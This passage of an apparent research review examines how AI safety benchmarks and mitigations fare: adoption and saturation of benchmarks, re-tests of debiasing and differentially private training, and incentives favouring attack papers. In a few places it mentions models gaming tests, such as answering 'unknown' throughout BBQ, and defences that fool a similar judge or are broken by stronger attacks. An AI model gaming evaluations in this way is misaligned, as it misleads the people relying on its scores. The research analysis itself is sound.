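The 31 benchmarks showed no clear advantage in citations. The group concluded that any real difference is small, but its 95% interval allows for a larger one, running from −0.09 (a slight disadvantage for benchmarks) to 0.31 (an advantage nearly as large as the one in stars). The other papers usually had higher averages, which suggests that a few of them were cited very heavily, so an author hoping for a very highly cited paper would have had no obvious reason to choose a benchmark.

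This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but other versions could still be true. The 382 papers include attacks and analyses as well as defences, so the study doesn't compare benchmarks with mitigations. It also counts citations per paper rather than per month of work. If a benchmark takes half as long to produce as a defence and both get 50 citations, the benchmark gets twice as many citations per month of work. Authors may also expect more citations than they receive.

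The result for stars also needs care because it excludes papers without accessible code, which make up more than half of the comparison group. Still, it fits how people use the two kinds of work. People download and run benchmarks, and starring one is a convenient way to find it again.

### What developers report when they release a model

Röttger and colleagues checked which safety datasets companies reported using. On 25 July 2024, they took the 50 highest-ranked entries on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The entries came from 29 model releases, all by companies. They read the technical report, blog post or model card for each release.

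Developers reported no safety evaluation for 13 of the 29 models. One of these was GPT-4o, the strongest model at the time, whose release post mentioned safety measures but gave no figures. For each of the other 16, developers reported at least one quantitative result. They used undisclosed private data for 11 of the 16, and for three of those 11 (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) they used only such data.

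Open datasets appeared in 13 releases. Developers used 14 different datasets, six of which appeared in only one release each. TruthfulQA appeared in eight releases and BBQ in six, and no other dataset appeared in more than three. Developers often presented TruthfulQA as a test of ability rather than safety.

Developers used at most 14 of the 85 datasets in the group's catalogue from before 2024, or 16%. Their share of all 144 datasets would be misleadingly low, because the catalogue continues for almost five months after the date of the leaderboard. Older datasets seem to have had an advantage. The five most reported all dated from 2022 or earlier, even though more than two-thirds of the catalogue was newer. A developer has good reason to prefer an old test, because it can compare its score with those of earlier models.

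These figures describe mid-2024, and practice may have changed a good deal since then. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 evaluation reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks used at least once. That total covers tests of every kind, including mathematics and programming, and the paper doesn't separate the safety tests or the reports from 2025. It therefore doesn't show whether developers have taken up more of the academic safety benchmarks since Röttger and colleagues looked.

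### Tests that models pass and tests that nobody runs

A benchmark can fall out of use because leading models all do well on it, in which case it has served at least part of its purpose. It can also be abandoned because hardly anyone adopted it, and then the work of making it was largely wasted. An inactive repository doesn't show which of these happened.

Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. Most cover general abilities, but a few concern trustworthiness, including TruthfulQA and AIR-Bench, a safety test whose categories come from regulations and company policies. For each benchmark they took the best and fifth-best scores and asked whether the gap was large compared with the random error in the scores:

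R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the leading models is tiny compared with the error, and close to 0 when the models are clearly apart. On Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which the group calls high saturation, and 14 scored at least 0.9.

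The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the group entered test length into the error formula. Random error shrinks as a test gets longer, and a few benchmarks in the sample are so long that they would hardly ever count as saturated. To limit this effect, the group used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, but its standard error is calculated as if it had about 29. With a gap of 6.7 points and a standard error of 8.6, its index is 0.55, or moderate. With all 817 questions in the formula, the standard error would be about 1.6 points and the index almost zero.

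The group's own check also supports this. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. Their ranking is therefore much more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

A high index also doesn't prove that the leading models are near the highest achievable score. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark "saturated" only when those models have similar scores near that maximum, and "stagnated" when the scores are similar but lower. They rarely know the maximum, though, so the index uses the best score so far instead. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of general abilities, had an index of 0.99 although its leading models scored only about 79%, which left room for a better model to score higher.

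Ott and colleagues found such late advances in an earlier, much broader survey. They took 1,079 score histories in language and vision from Papers With Code, a website that collected published benchmark results, and grouped them by shape. In 460 the best score rose steadily, and in 378 it rose early and then levelled off. In the other 241 it stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, so anyone who had retired those benchmarks during the flat period would have missed the jump.

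The same survey gives a better idea of neglect. Of the 3,765 benchmarks with at least one reported result, only 51% had results from three or more different dates. Use was also very uneven. Among language datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined. Ott and colleagues estimated that the website held only about a third of all record-setting results, so some benchmarks that looked neglected were probably used in work it missed. Even so, a great many results would have to be missing for wide use to have been the norm.

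Benchmarks outside trustworthiness research are also neglected, and those from well-known institutions have an advantage there too. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading university or company, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own public leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. A leaderboard may attract users, or creators may build one only when they already expect interest.

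The two studies describe different parts of the same population. Akhtar and colleagues accepted only benchmarks with up-to-date leaderboards and scores for several models, and those they took from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. A benchmark that nobody runs can't meet these conditions, and its saturation can't be measured. Their results therefore show how long successful benchmarks stay informative, which is often not very long. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% already had a high index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference between the age groups was not statistically significant.

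A safety benchmark can saturate because somebody has reduced the failure it tests for, perhaps with methods that never appeared in an academic paper. The test may then still be worth running to check that the failure hasn't come back, even though it no longer ranks the leading models. But high scores can also mean that models saw the questions during training or learned to evade them, as when a model answers "unknown" throughout BBQ and looks almost unbiased. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, such as leaked questions, wrong answers or unbalanced samples, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

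### Design faults that may limit use

Some benchmarks may go unused because developers can learn little from their scores. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks against standards from safety engineering, where risk depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

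| Feature | Share of 210 benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed test data | 89% |
| Only known, predefined risks | 81% |
| Mainly pass-or-fail scoring | 79% |
| Single exchanges instead of conversations | 68% |
| Definitions based on an outside framework, regulation or social standard | 38% |
| Creators specify which risks the test leaves out | 34% |

The last row is probably the most serious for a potential user. Suppose a company wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers. A good score on a general safety benchmark is hard to interpret unless its creators explain what they did not test, such as long conversations in which a risk emerges gradually. Otherwise the company has to read through the questions to work out the gaps, and it may find it easier to write a private test.

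Pass-or-fail scores have a similar problem. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 81% of a benchmark's prompts about sexual content and 85% of those about violence and extremism, which makes the two risks look about equal. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests occur in a large collection of real conversations. They estimated that about 1.15% of all queries would lead to harmful answers about sexual content and 0.12% to harmful answers about violence and extremism, almost a tenfold difference. The calculation doesn't account for severity, and the group found only 36 benchmarks that distinguish between degrees of harm. For 14 of these, the creators gave a principled reason for the scale.

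Scores from different benchmarks are also hard to combine. Solanke found in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* that "safety score" means keeping forbidden information secret in one benchmark, safety for individual students in another and a weighted measure of medical safety in a third. A higher refusal rate is better in some benchmarks, where the requests are harmful, and worse in others, where they are harmless. A developer who picks tests by the names of their metrics could easily compare unrelated scores.

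Yu and colleagues did not measure use, so we can only infer whether these faults keep people away. Several of the faults are too common to explain much of the difference in use between benchmarks. If 89% of benchmarks have fixed data, then both the popular and the neglected ones mostly have fixed data. BBQ and TruthfulQA are fixed sets of single questions, and they were the two safety datasets that developers reported most often in 2024. This format makes them poor models of real conversation, but it also makes them cheap to run and their results easy to compare across years. A more realistic test, with long conversations and questions that change, might measure safety better and still be used less.

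## How published mitigations hold up when re-tested

Benchmarks go unused because models saturate them or nobody adopts them. Mitigations can also go unused, but a later test may show that one never worked as well as its inventors thought. The clearest example is an attempt to remove gender bias from word embeddings, which many language programs relied on before the models behind today's chatbots were developed.

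### Taking gender out of word embeddings

A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Related words get similar vectors. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so a program can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to what?" by adding and subtracting vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied the same arithmetic to an embedding trained on Google News and got the "homemaker" of the title.

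The group, from Boston University and Microsoft Research, took the differences between ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" and calculated the main direction that they share. They then measured how far words that ought to be neutral lean along that direction, g:

direct bias = average of |cos(w, g)| over all neutral words w

Here cos(w, g) is 0 for a word with no component along the gender direction, and 1 or −1 for a word that points entirely along it. The average for 327 occupations was 0.08.

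Their main method, hard debiasing, subtracts the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along g and rescales what is left. It then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". The group proved that every neutral word, such as "babysit", ends up equally close to both words in each pair. The method doesn't require retraining the embedding.

The test of whether people would notice the change used 150 computer-generated analogies based on "she" and "he", each shown to ten crowdworkers. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before debiasing and in 6% afterwards. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by no more than 0.4 points.

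Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, ran different tests on the same debiased embedding. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly towards each gender before debiasing and had an algorithm split all 1,000 into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' old leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original embedding and about 50% for a random split. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the old leanings of 4,000 others. It was correct for about 89% of them, compared with 98% for the original embedding.

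A little algebra explains how so much bias survived. The similarity of two words has two parts:

similarity of w and v = (lean of w × lean of v) + similarity in all other directions

Hard debiasing removes only the first part. For two occupations with the average lean of 0.08, that part is at most 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, on a scale from −1 to 1, so removing it hardly changes how close the words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that learns something about one of these words can apply it to the others. For example, Gonen and Goldberg note that software for sorting CVs could learn to favour men without using any explicitly gendered word.

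The original metric missed this because it measures what hard debiasing removes, so the direct bias of neutral words is always zero afterwards, whatever else the embedding contains. The crowdworkers' judgements were more independent, but the crowdworkers saw only analogies that the program had built from the same she–he direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about the gap, which they called indirect bias. They calculated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations closest to "softball". But they had no ground truth for indirect bias, so they could not say how much remained across the whole vocabulary.

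Gonen and Goldberg found the same weakness in GN-GloVe, a 2018 method that trains an embedding to store gender in a single number, which users can then discard. The split into two groups still matched the original gender leanings of 85.6% of words, and the classifier was right about 97% of the time. GN-GloVe works differently from hard debiasing but uses the same definition of bias, so the weakness more likely comes from the definition than from either method's design.

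These re-tests show that information about gender is still in the embedding, but not that a program using it will treat people unfairly. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested whether a common embedding score correlates with unequal performance in applications. According to *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), which re-analyses the question, the earlier group made embeddings ranging from debiased to deliberately over-biased and found that the two measures usually did not correlate. So neither the 2016 success nor the 2019 failure shows whether hard debiasing would have made a CV sorter fairer. About a third of papers on bias in language processing dealt with word embeddings, so a good deal of work depended on an untested link between embedding scores and unfairness in applications.

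### Debiasing the next generation of models

Hard debiasing was designed for word embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. Models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a new vector for a word in every sentence. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) points out that debiasing methods for fixed vectors do not apply directly to these models. Within about two years of its publication, hard debiasing therefore could not be used on newer models unless someone adapted it.

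Someone did. SentenceDebias, from 2020, collects sentences that contain words such as "he" or "she", swaps the gendered words to make pairs, and uses the differences to find a bias direction for whole sentences. It then subtracts that direction, as hard debiasing does for words. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), of McGill University and the Mila institute, re-tested it in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, along with four other methods:

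- Word swapping is the older data-balancing technique that did about as well as BMBI on BBQ.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network more often than usual during extra training.
- INLP trains a classifier to detect gender, say, in the model's vectors, removes what the classifier used, and repeats.
- Self-Debias leaves the model unchanged. It works out which words the model would favour if told to write something discriminatory, and makes those words less likely.

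The table gives results on StereoSet, one of the three bias tests that Meade and colleagues used. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotyped wording to its opposite, so 50 means no preference.

| Method | BERT, gender | BERT, race | GPT-2, gender | GPT-2, race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.3 | 57.0 | 62.7 | 58.9 |
| Word swapping | 59.6 | 56.7 | 64.0 | 57.3 |
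| Dropout | 60.7 | 57.1 | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| INLP | 57.3 | 57.3 | 60.2 | 59.0 |
| Self-Debias | 59.3 | 54.3 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.4 | 57.8 | 56.1 | 56.4 |

Thirteen of the 20 scores improved, but only one, SentenceDebias on gender in GPT-2, improved by much more than three points. SentenceDebias also made BERT slightly worse on race. Self-Debias was the only method that improved the scores in all four columns.

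Even these improvements are hard to interpret. Meade and colleagues found that models with better bias scores often became worse at predicting ordinary text. A model that chose between wordings at random would score a perfect 50 on StereoSet, so some of the apparent debiasing may just reflect damage to the model's language ability. However, the methods had little effect on how well models learned practical language tasks afterwards.

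Methods for still newer models have similar problems. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* tested techniques including two that alter a model's internal activity or output probabilities as it runs, and one that edits its parameters. The methods shifted biases they did not target and sometimes catastrophically damaged general language ability, though larger models withstood this better. Outside bias research, many published defences for language models have also failed under stronger later tests.

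### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differentially private training has a much better record. It addresses a different failure, in which a model memorizes personal details from its training data and later reveals them. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

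A small ε (epsilon) means strong protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. With ε = 2, for example, one person's record can make a given result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) showed how to train neural networks privately with a method called DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the model's parameters, averages these changes and takes a small step. DP-SGD also shrinks any example's change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no single record can have a large effect, and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect.

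Each training step loses some privacy, so the group also needed a way to add up the losses. Their "moments accountant" proved a much tighter limit on the total than earlier methods could. In one example with 10,000 steps, the best previous method gave ε = 9.34, which allows a single record to make a result up to about 11,400 times as likely. For the same training run, with the same noise, the new accounting gave ε = 1.26, which lowers that limit to about 3.5 times.

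The DP-SGD paper came from Google, so the method is only partly an academic success. Private versions of stochastic gradient descent already existed. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) lists one from 2013 by Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate, and *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) describes DP-SGD's moments accountant as an improvement on an analysis by Bassily and others.

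Google then put the idea into Gboard, its phone keyboard, which learns from what people type. Its engineers first used a variant of DP-SGD. By the time of *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), they had switched to DP-FTRL, which does not require uniform random sampling of the data. Such sampling is difficult when the data are on phones that connect at different times. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that every Gboard language model trained on user data now has a differential privacy guarantee. By then Google had switched again, to BLT-DP-FTRL, so the guarantee no longer depends on the original method.

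DP-SGD is still used for research models. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, entirely with DP-SGD and released it in 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested about a million samples of training text and found no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized some. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) describes the library behind VaultGemma as actively maintained.

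The protection makes models much less capable. The noise obscures what the model should learn unless each training step averages over a very large batch. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, yet it answered only 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size. Its developers judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

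### What the guarantee leaves out

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, later re-tested VaultGemma in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They used passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on similar data, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B.

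This is consistent with the guarantee, which treats each copy of a repeated passage as a separate record. Under the standard rule for groups of records, ε is multiplied by the number of copies. Five copies would raise it from 2 to 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. Diwan and colleagues don't know how often each passage appears in VaultGemma's training data, which they couldn't see. Their result is still useful to anyone who takes "private" to mean that a model won't repeat personal details, because details that appear on many web pages get much less protection.

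*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that the usual proof covers only the noisy total of the changes in a batch, while many programs then divide this total by the actual or expected batch size. The divisor can depend slightly on whether a record is present. The group calculated that this weakens the guarantee in some settings, and more so as the number of parameters grows. They also tested four implementations on small datasets and measured more leakage than the standard guarantee allows. This objection probably doesn't apply to VaultGemma, because its batches have a fixed size and its privacy calculation compares a record with a blank in the same place, which leaves the dataset's size unchanged.

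Private training can also make models hallucinate more. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained an older open model, GPT-J 6B, on Wikipedia articles it had not seen. They then had it write articles on the same topics and used another model to check each claim. For articles about AI, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with ε = 16, and 31.6% with the stricter ε = 8. Before this training the figure was 32.9%, so the ε = 8 model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. The gap was smaller for science articles, where 56.1% of claims were correct after ordinary training and about 53.5% after private training at either setting.

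Human checkers also judged the private model less accurate, at least among the better articles, although they often disagreed with the automatic checker. VaultGemma, too, got fewer facts right than the non-private Gemma models. This is probably because private training limits what a model can learn from any one example, and a rare fact may appear in only a few. When the model hasn't learned a fact, it tends to write something false rather than leave the fact out.

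### Learning from preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, has lasted for other reasons. Developers often train chatbots on pairs of answers to the same prompt, after a person or another model has marked one answer as better. The older approach first trains a separate model to predict these judgements and then uses reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards answers that this second model scores highly. DPO does without the second model. For each pair it calculates

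margin = ln(new ÷ old probability of the better answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the worse answer)

loss = −ln σ(β × margin)

The old probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Developers can prepare the pairs in advance, so the procedure resembles ordinary fine-tuning.

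Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024 and again in the last stage of training for Llama 4 in 2025. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO on Olmo 3 before a final stage of reinforcement learning and released the model in November 2025. Many developers of closed models publish too little about their training to show whether they use DPO.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a mitigation only in a loose sense. It makes a model more truthful or less harmful if the people choosing between answers prefer truthful and safe ones, but it makes a model chattier just as easily if they prefer chatty ones. DPO's continued use shows that an academic training method can spread quickly through industry, but not that the safety gains from any particular set of preferences carry over to the next model.

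### What the survivors share

A guarantee does not reliably predict whether a mitigation will last. Differential privacy has one and has lasted, but DPO has also lasted with no guarantee of safe behaviour, and hard debiasing did not last despite having a guarantee. The 2016 proof for hard debiasing is still valid, but it covers only the distance between neutral words and pairs such as "he" and "she", and much of the bias was outside that measure. Differentially private training has a milder form of the same problem, since its proof covers single records and people also care about details that appear in many.

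Certified robustness is a harder test for the idea, because its guarantee covers what people want, that small changes to an input cannot alter the output. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* reports, from a 2023 review, that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often do not scale cleanly to larger or more realistic ones. This may be because many certification methods must account for how a particular network responds to every nearby input, which gets harder as networks grow. Lack of effort is not the explanation, since the review cites 162 defence papers. By contrast, the proof for DP-SGD concerns only the training steps, and the standard version is the same for a network of any size. Wang and colleagues' objection is important because, if they are right, some versions of DP-SGD do depend on size.

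Low overhead also doesn't distinguish the mitigations that held up from those that failed. Hard debiasing failed even though it needed only one pass over a finished embedding, while VaultGemma's privacy protection held up but left the model's quality years behind that of non-private models.

Fit with existing training methods looks like a more promising explanation for why some mitigations last. DP-SGD and DPO both change how training updates are calculated, and developers still train models through repeated small updates, as they did in 2016. A new architecture therefore doesn't make either method obsolete. Hard debiasing changed a component that the field soon replaced, and each attempt to revive it needed a new design and new tests.

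DPO and differential privacy, the two mitigations that held up, have commercial uses besides safety. DPO makes chatbots more pleasant to use. Differential privacy lets Google learn from what Gboard users type with less risk of exposing it. Xu and Zhang report that adapting small models to how people really write has improved important measures of typing quality by 3% to 13%. A company might want either method even if it had little interest in trustworthiness research, whereas fairer word vectors offered no comparable commercial benefit.

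These cases are few and all well known, so they can suggest an explanation but not establish one. Self-Debias is a reason for caution. It needs no retraining, works on any model whose output probabilities are available, and did best in the re-test by Meade and colleagues, but none of this shows that anyone deployed it.

### Failures and successes that go unrecorded

Published re-tests give a distorted picture of how mitigations fare. A researcher who shows that a popular method doesn't work can publish the result, as Gonen and Goldberg did, but an engineer who finds that a method works well and adds it to a product usually has no reason to write about it, and the employer may prefer to keep it secret. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* quotes a review of attacks that copy models from phones and other devices, whose authors were "not aware of industry defense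 solutions" for several kinds of attack. Companies may have no such defences, or they may not have disclosed them.

Companies also have reasons not to publicize failures. If a team tries a published method and drops it after a week, there is no public record of the attempt, so outsiders hear mainly about successes that make good publicity. Most of the evidence on Gboard and VaultGemma, for example, comes from Google. Academic re-tests therefore probably make mitigations look worse than they are, while company announcements probably make them look better. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

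A census of every mitigation published at a few conferences in one year would help, but a brief search found none. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) is the closest work, though it is about reproducibility more generally. It uses the kind of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. These methods would suit mitigations well because they can include cases that have not failed yet. A mitigation that still works after four years would count as having lasted at least that long.

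Nobody seems to have done such a census, perhaps because it would be laborious. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls replicability "highly understudied" throughout machine learning, probably because replication is so demanding. The paper defines replication as another team reaching similar results with its own code and perhaps different data. Benchmarks have catalogues that record when someone last updated them. Until mitigations have a similar catalogue, the claim that few of them last will rest on examples, and so will any claim that benchmarks last longer.

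## Theoretical accounts of why evaluation work pays better

Because no census of mitigations exists, explanations of why academics produce few durable ones rely heavily on theory. Most of that theory comes from computer security and general studies of science, and some of it only partly applies to benchmarks.

### One failure and all possible failures

To show that a model has a weakness, a researcher needs one case in which it fails. To show that a mitigation protects the model, the researcher has to rule out failure in every case that the claim covers:

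weakness: the model fails on some input in scope

protection: the model fails on no input in scope

One counterexample refutes a claim that a system is protected, but no number of successes proves it unless someone can check every case. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, mentions using a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record neither proves the password safe nor refutes someone who calls it unsafe, because a thief may guess it tomorrow. Herley concludes that protective measures pile up, since a new threat can justify adding one but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary. Benchmarks may pile up in the same way, because a newly suspected failure justifies a new test and good scores on an old test never prove that the field can do without it.

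The argument is strongest where an attacker looks for the worst case. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares testing a defence to proving a theorem, because the tester must argue that no attack can succeed. It reports that stronger attacks later broke most published defences. As a partial remedy, it proposes planting adversarial examples in a defended model and checking whether the tester's attack finds them. If the attack misses these, its failure to find others is poor evidence that the defence works.

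A proof can cover every case, but it holds only under its assumptions. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Researchers proved that information in it flows only as the security policy permits. Five years later, the discovery of Spectre, a leak in the processor, showed that real systems could violate this property.

Many claims about mitigations are more modest. Ma and colleagues claimed that BMBI lowers the average bias score on BBQ, and one biased answer doesn't refute a claim about an average. Even in security, an imperfect defence can be worth having. *The worst truism in information security* disputes the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. It argues that defenders are winning as long as an undetected break-in costs more than the assets are worth. Monitoring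 can even mean that the attacker has to be perfect, because a single mistake may expose the intrusion.

A benchmark needs more than one failure, because its creators have to show that the items measure what they are meant to. When a developer cites a good score as evidence that a model is safe, the score has to support a claim about cases the test left out. Benchmarks therefore have the logical advantage only while models fail them.

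### The odds of passing every re-test

A simple calculation shows how demanding repeated re-tests can be. If a method has the same chance p of passing each of n independent re-tests, then

chance of passing all of them = pⁿ

With p = 90% and n = 10, the result is about 35%. These figures are invented, and the result changes a great deal with both:

| Chance of passing each re-test | All 5 | All 10 | All 20 |
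| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The same arithmetic helps anyone looking for weaknesses. If each of ten models independently has a 10% chance of failing a new test, the chance that at least one fails is 65%.

Real re-tests, however, are not independent, because models share training data and designs. A method that works on one model is therefore more likely to work on the next. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study did not test mitigations, but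 its results give reason to doubt that re-tests on ten current models are ten independent trials. If the results were perfectly correlated, a method with a 90% chance of passing one re-test would have a 90% chance of passing all ten.

Differences between methods have a similar effect. Suppose that 80% of methods are sound and pass each re-test 99% of the time, while the other 20% are flawed and pass 54% of the time. The average pass rate is still 90%, but about 72% of methods now pass all ten re-tests, nearly all of them sound. The 35% figure is therefore too low if most failures come from a few bad methods, but too high if the tests get harder, as they do when attackers study a defence before designing the next attack. If methods have a 90% chance of passing each of the first five re-tests and a 70% chance of passing each of the last five, only about 10% would pass them all.

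### Papers per year

The argument from cost needs no difference in logic. If a researcher works on one project at a time and submits each paper once, then

expected papers per year = acceptance rate × 12 ÷ months per project

At equal acceptance rates, a four-month project yields three times as many papers per year as a twelve-month project. The figures in this table are also invented:

| Benchmark project | Mitigation project | Papers per year | Ratio |
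| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months, 25% accepted | 12 months, 25% accepted | 0.75 and 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 months, 25% accepted | 12 months, 50% accepted | 0.75 and 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 6 months, 25% accepted | 9 months, 25% accepted | 0.50 and 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 months, 25% accepted | 5 months, 25% accepted | 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.5 |

The last row is plausible, since writing and checking BBQ's templates took a lot of work, whereas a debiasing prompt may be one sentence long. Resubmission also narrows the gap. If authors keep submitting a paper until a conference accepts it, a 25% acceptance rate means three rejections on average. Two months of revision after each rejection would add an average of six months to every project. The projects then take 10 and 18 months, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.8.

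Counting papers also assumes that every paper earns the same credit. Chu and colleagues found no clear citation advantage for safety benchmarks, so if benchmarks do reward researchers more, it is more likely because they are faster to produce than because each paper earns more credit. But some researchers want a prize or a famous result more than a long list of publications. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found that rare, risky strategies in biomedicine and chemistry were over-represented among the most cited papers and the work of prize winners. Such a researcher might publish fewer papers for a small chance of a lasting mitigation.

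### Zhang's explanations for the surplus of attacks

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang gives several reasons why attack papers might outnumber defence papers. The study counts cited papers but has no data on review scores, project lengths or authors' motives, so these reasons are inferences, which Zhang supports with examples from the reviews. The counts also leave out benchmarks, so each reason needs a separate check before it is applied to them.

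One explanation is that an attack paper can be novel just by applying a known technique to a new target, and every new model is a new target. Zhang cites a review by Meeus and others, who describe how attempts to work out which texts were in language models' training data surged after the GPT models came out. This explanation applies only partly to benchmarks. Running an old benchmark on a new model produces new scores, but a new benchmark paper usually needs a new failure, language or setting. New kinds of product, such as agents that use a web browser, supply those.

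Reviewers also hold attacks, defences and benchmarks to different standards. An attack can succeed by working against one version of one model in favourable conditions. For example, attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model's updates often work best when each update comes from a single example. Reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and datasets, withstand attackers who adapt to it, and leave the model useful. Benchmark creators don't have to meet most of these requirements, because a test doesn't change the model and so can't damage it.

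Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that safety problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than older problems such as misclassified images. An attacker can type anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers therefore often use another model to judge the answers, and a defence with a filter similar to the judge may score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge also fails to detect. Developers also update closed models without notice, so two groups may test different versions. Most of these difficulties affect benchmarks as much as mitigations, but the need to show that a model remains useful falls mainly on mitigations, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe.

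Zhang argues that attacks also make better stories, because a trusted system fails and the paper explains why. A defence paper makes a more fragile claim, that a method withstood the attacks its authors tried, and a later attack can overturn it. The defence may also weaken another protection, such as privacy, while improving robustness. Benchmarks share much of the attack paper's advantage, because a table in which well-known models fail is easy to understand. Their findings can be reversed too, but when a benchmark saturates, people can attribute that to better models, whereas a broken defence looks like a mistake.

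Attacks may also bring a longer-lasting reputation than defences. According to Zhang, researchers tend to see an attack as revealing something basic about a system, even after the exploit stops working, but see a defence as a temporary repair. Of these reasons, this one applies least well to benchmarks, which also become outdated.

The argument about cost applies better to benchmarks. A laboratory can copy a neural network by measuring physical signals from the chip that runs it, using fairly accessible equipment, whereas protecting the network may require a new chip design. Zhang concludes that academia is better placed to demonstrate weaknesses than to build and maintain product protections. Academia is likewise better placed to produce benchmarks than mitigations when the mitigation has to go into a product, but not when any user can apply it, as with a prompt.

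Finally, Zhang points to company secrecy, which may make mitigations look rarer than they are. But developers also run many of their safety tests on undisclosed data, so secrecy may hide benchmarks too.

These reasons probably do not come only from the nature of attack and defence, because attack papers would then lead at every kind of conference, and they slightly trail defence papers at general machine-learning conferences.

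### Models of scientific credit

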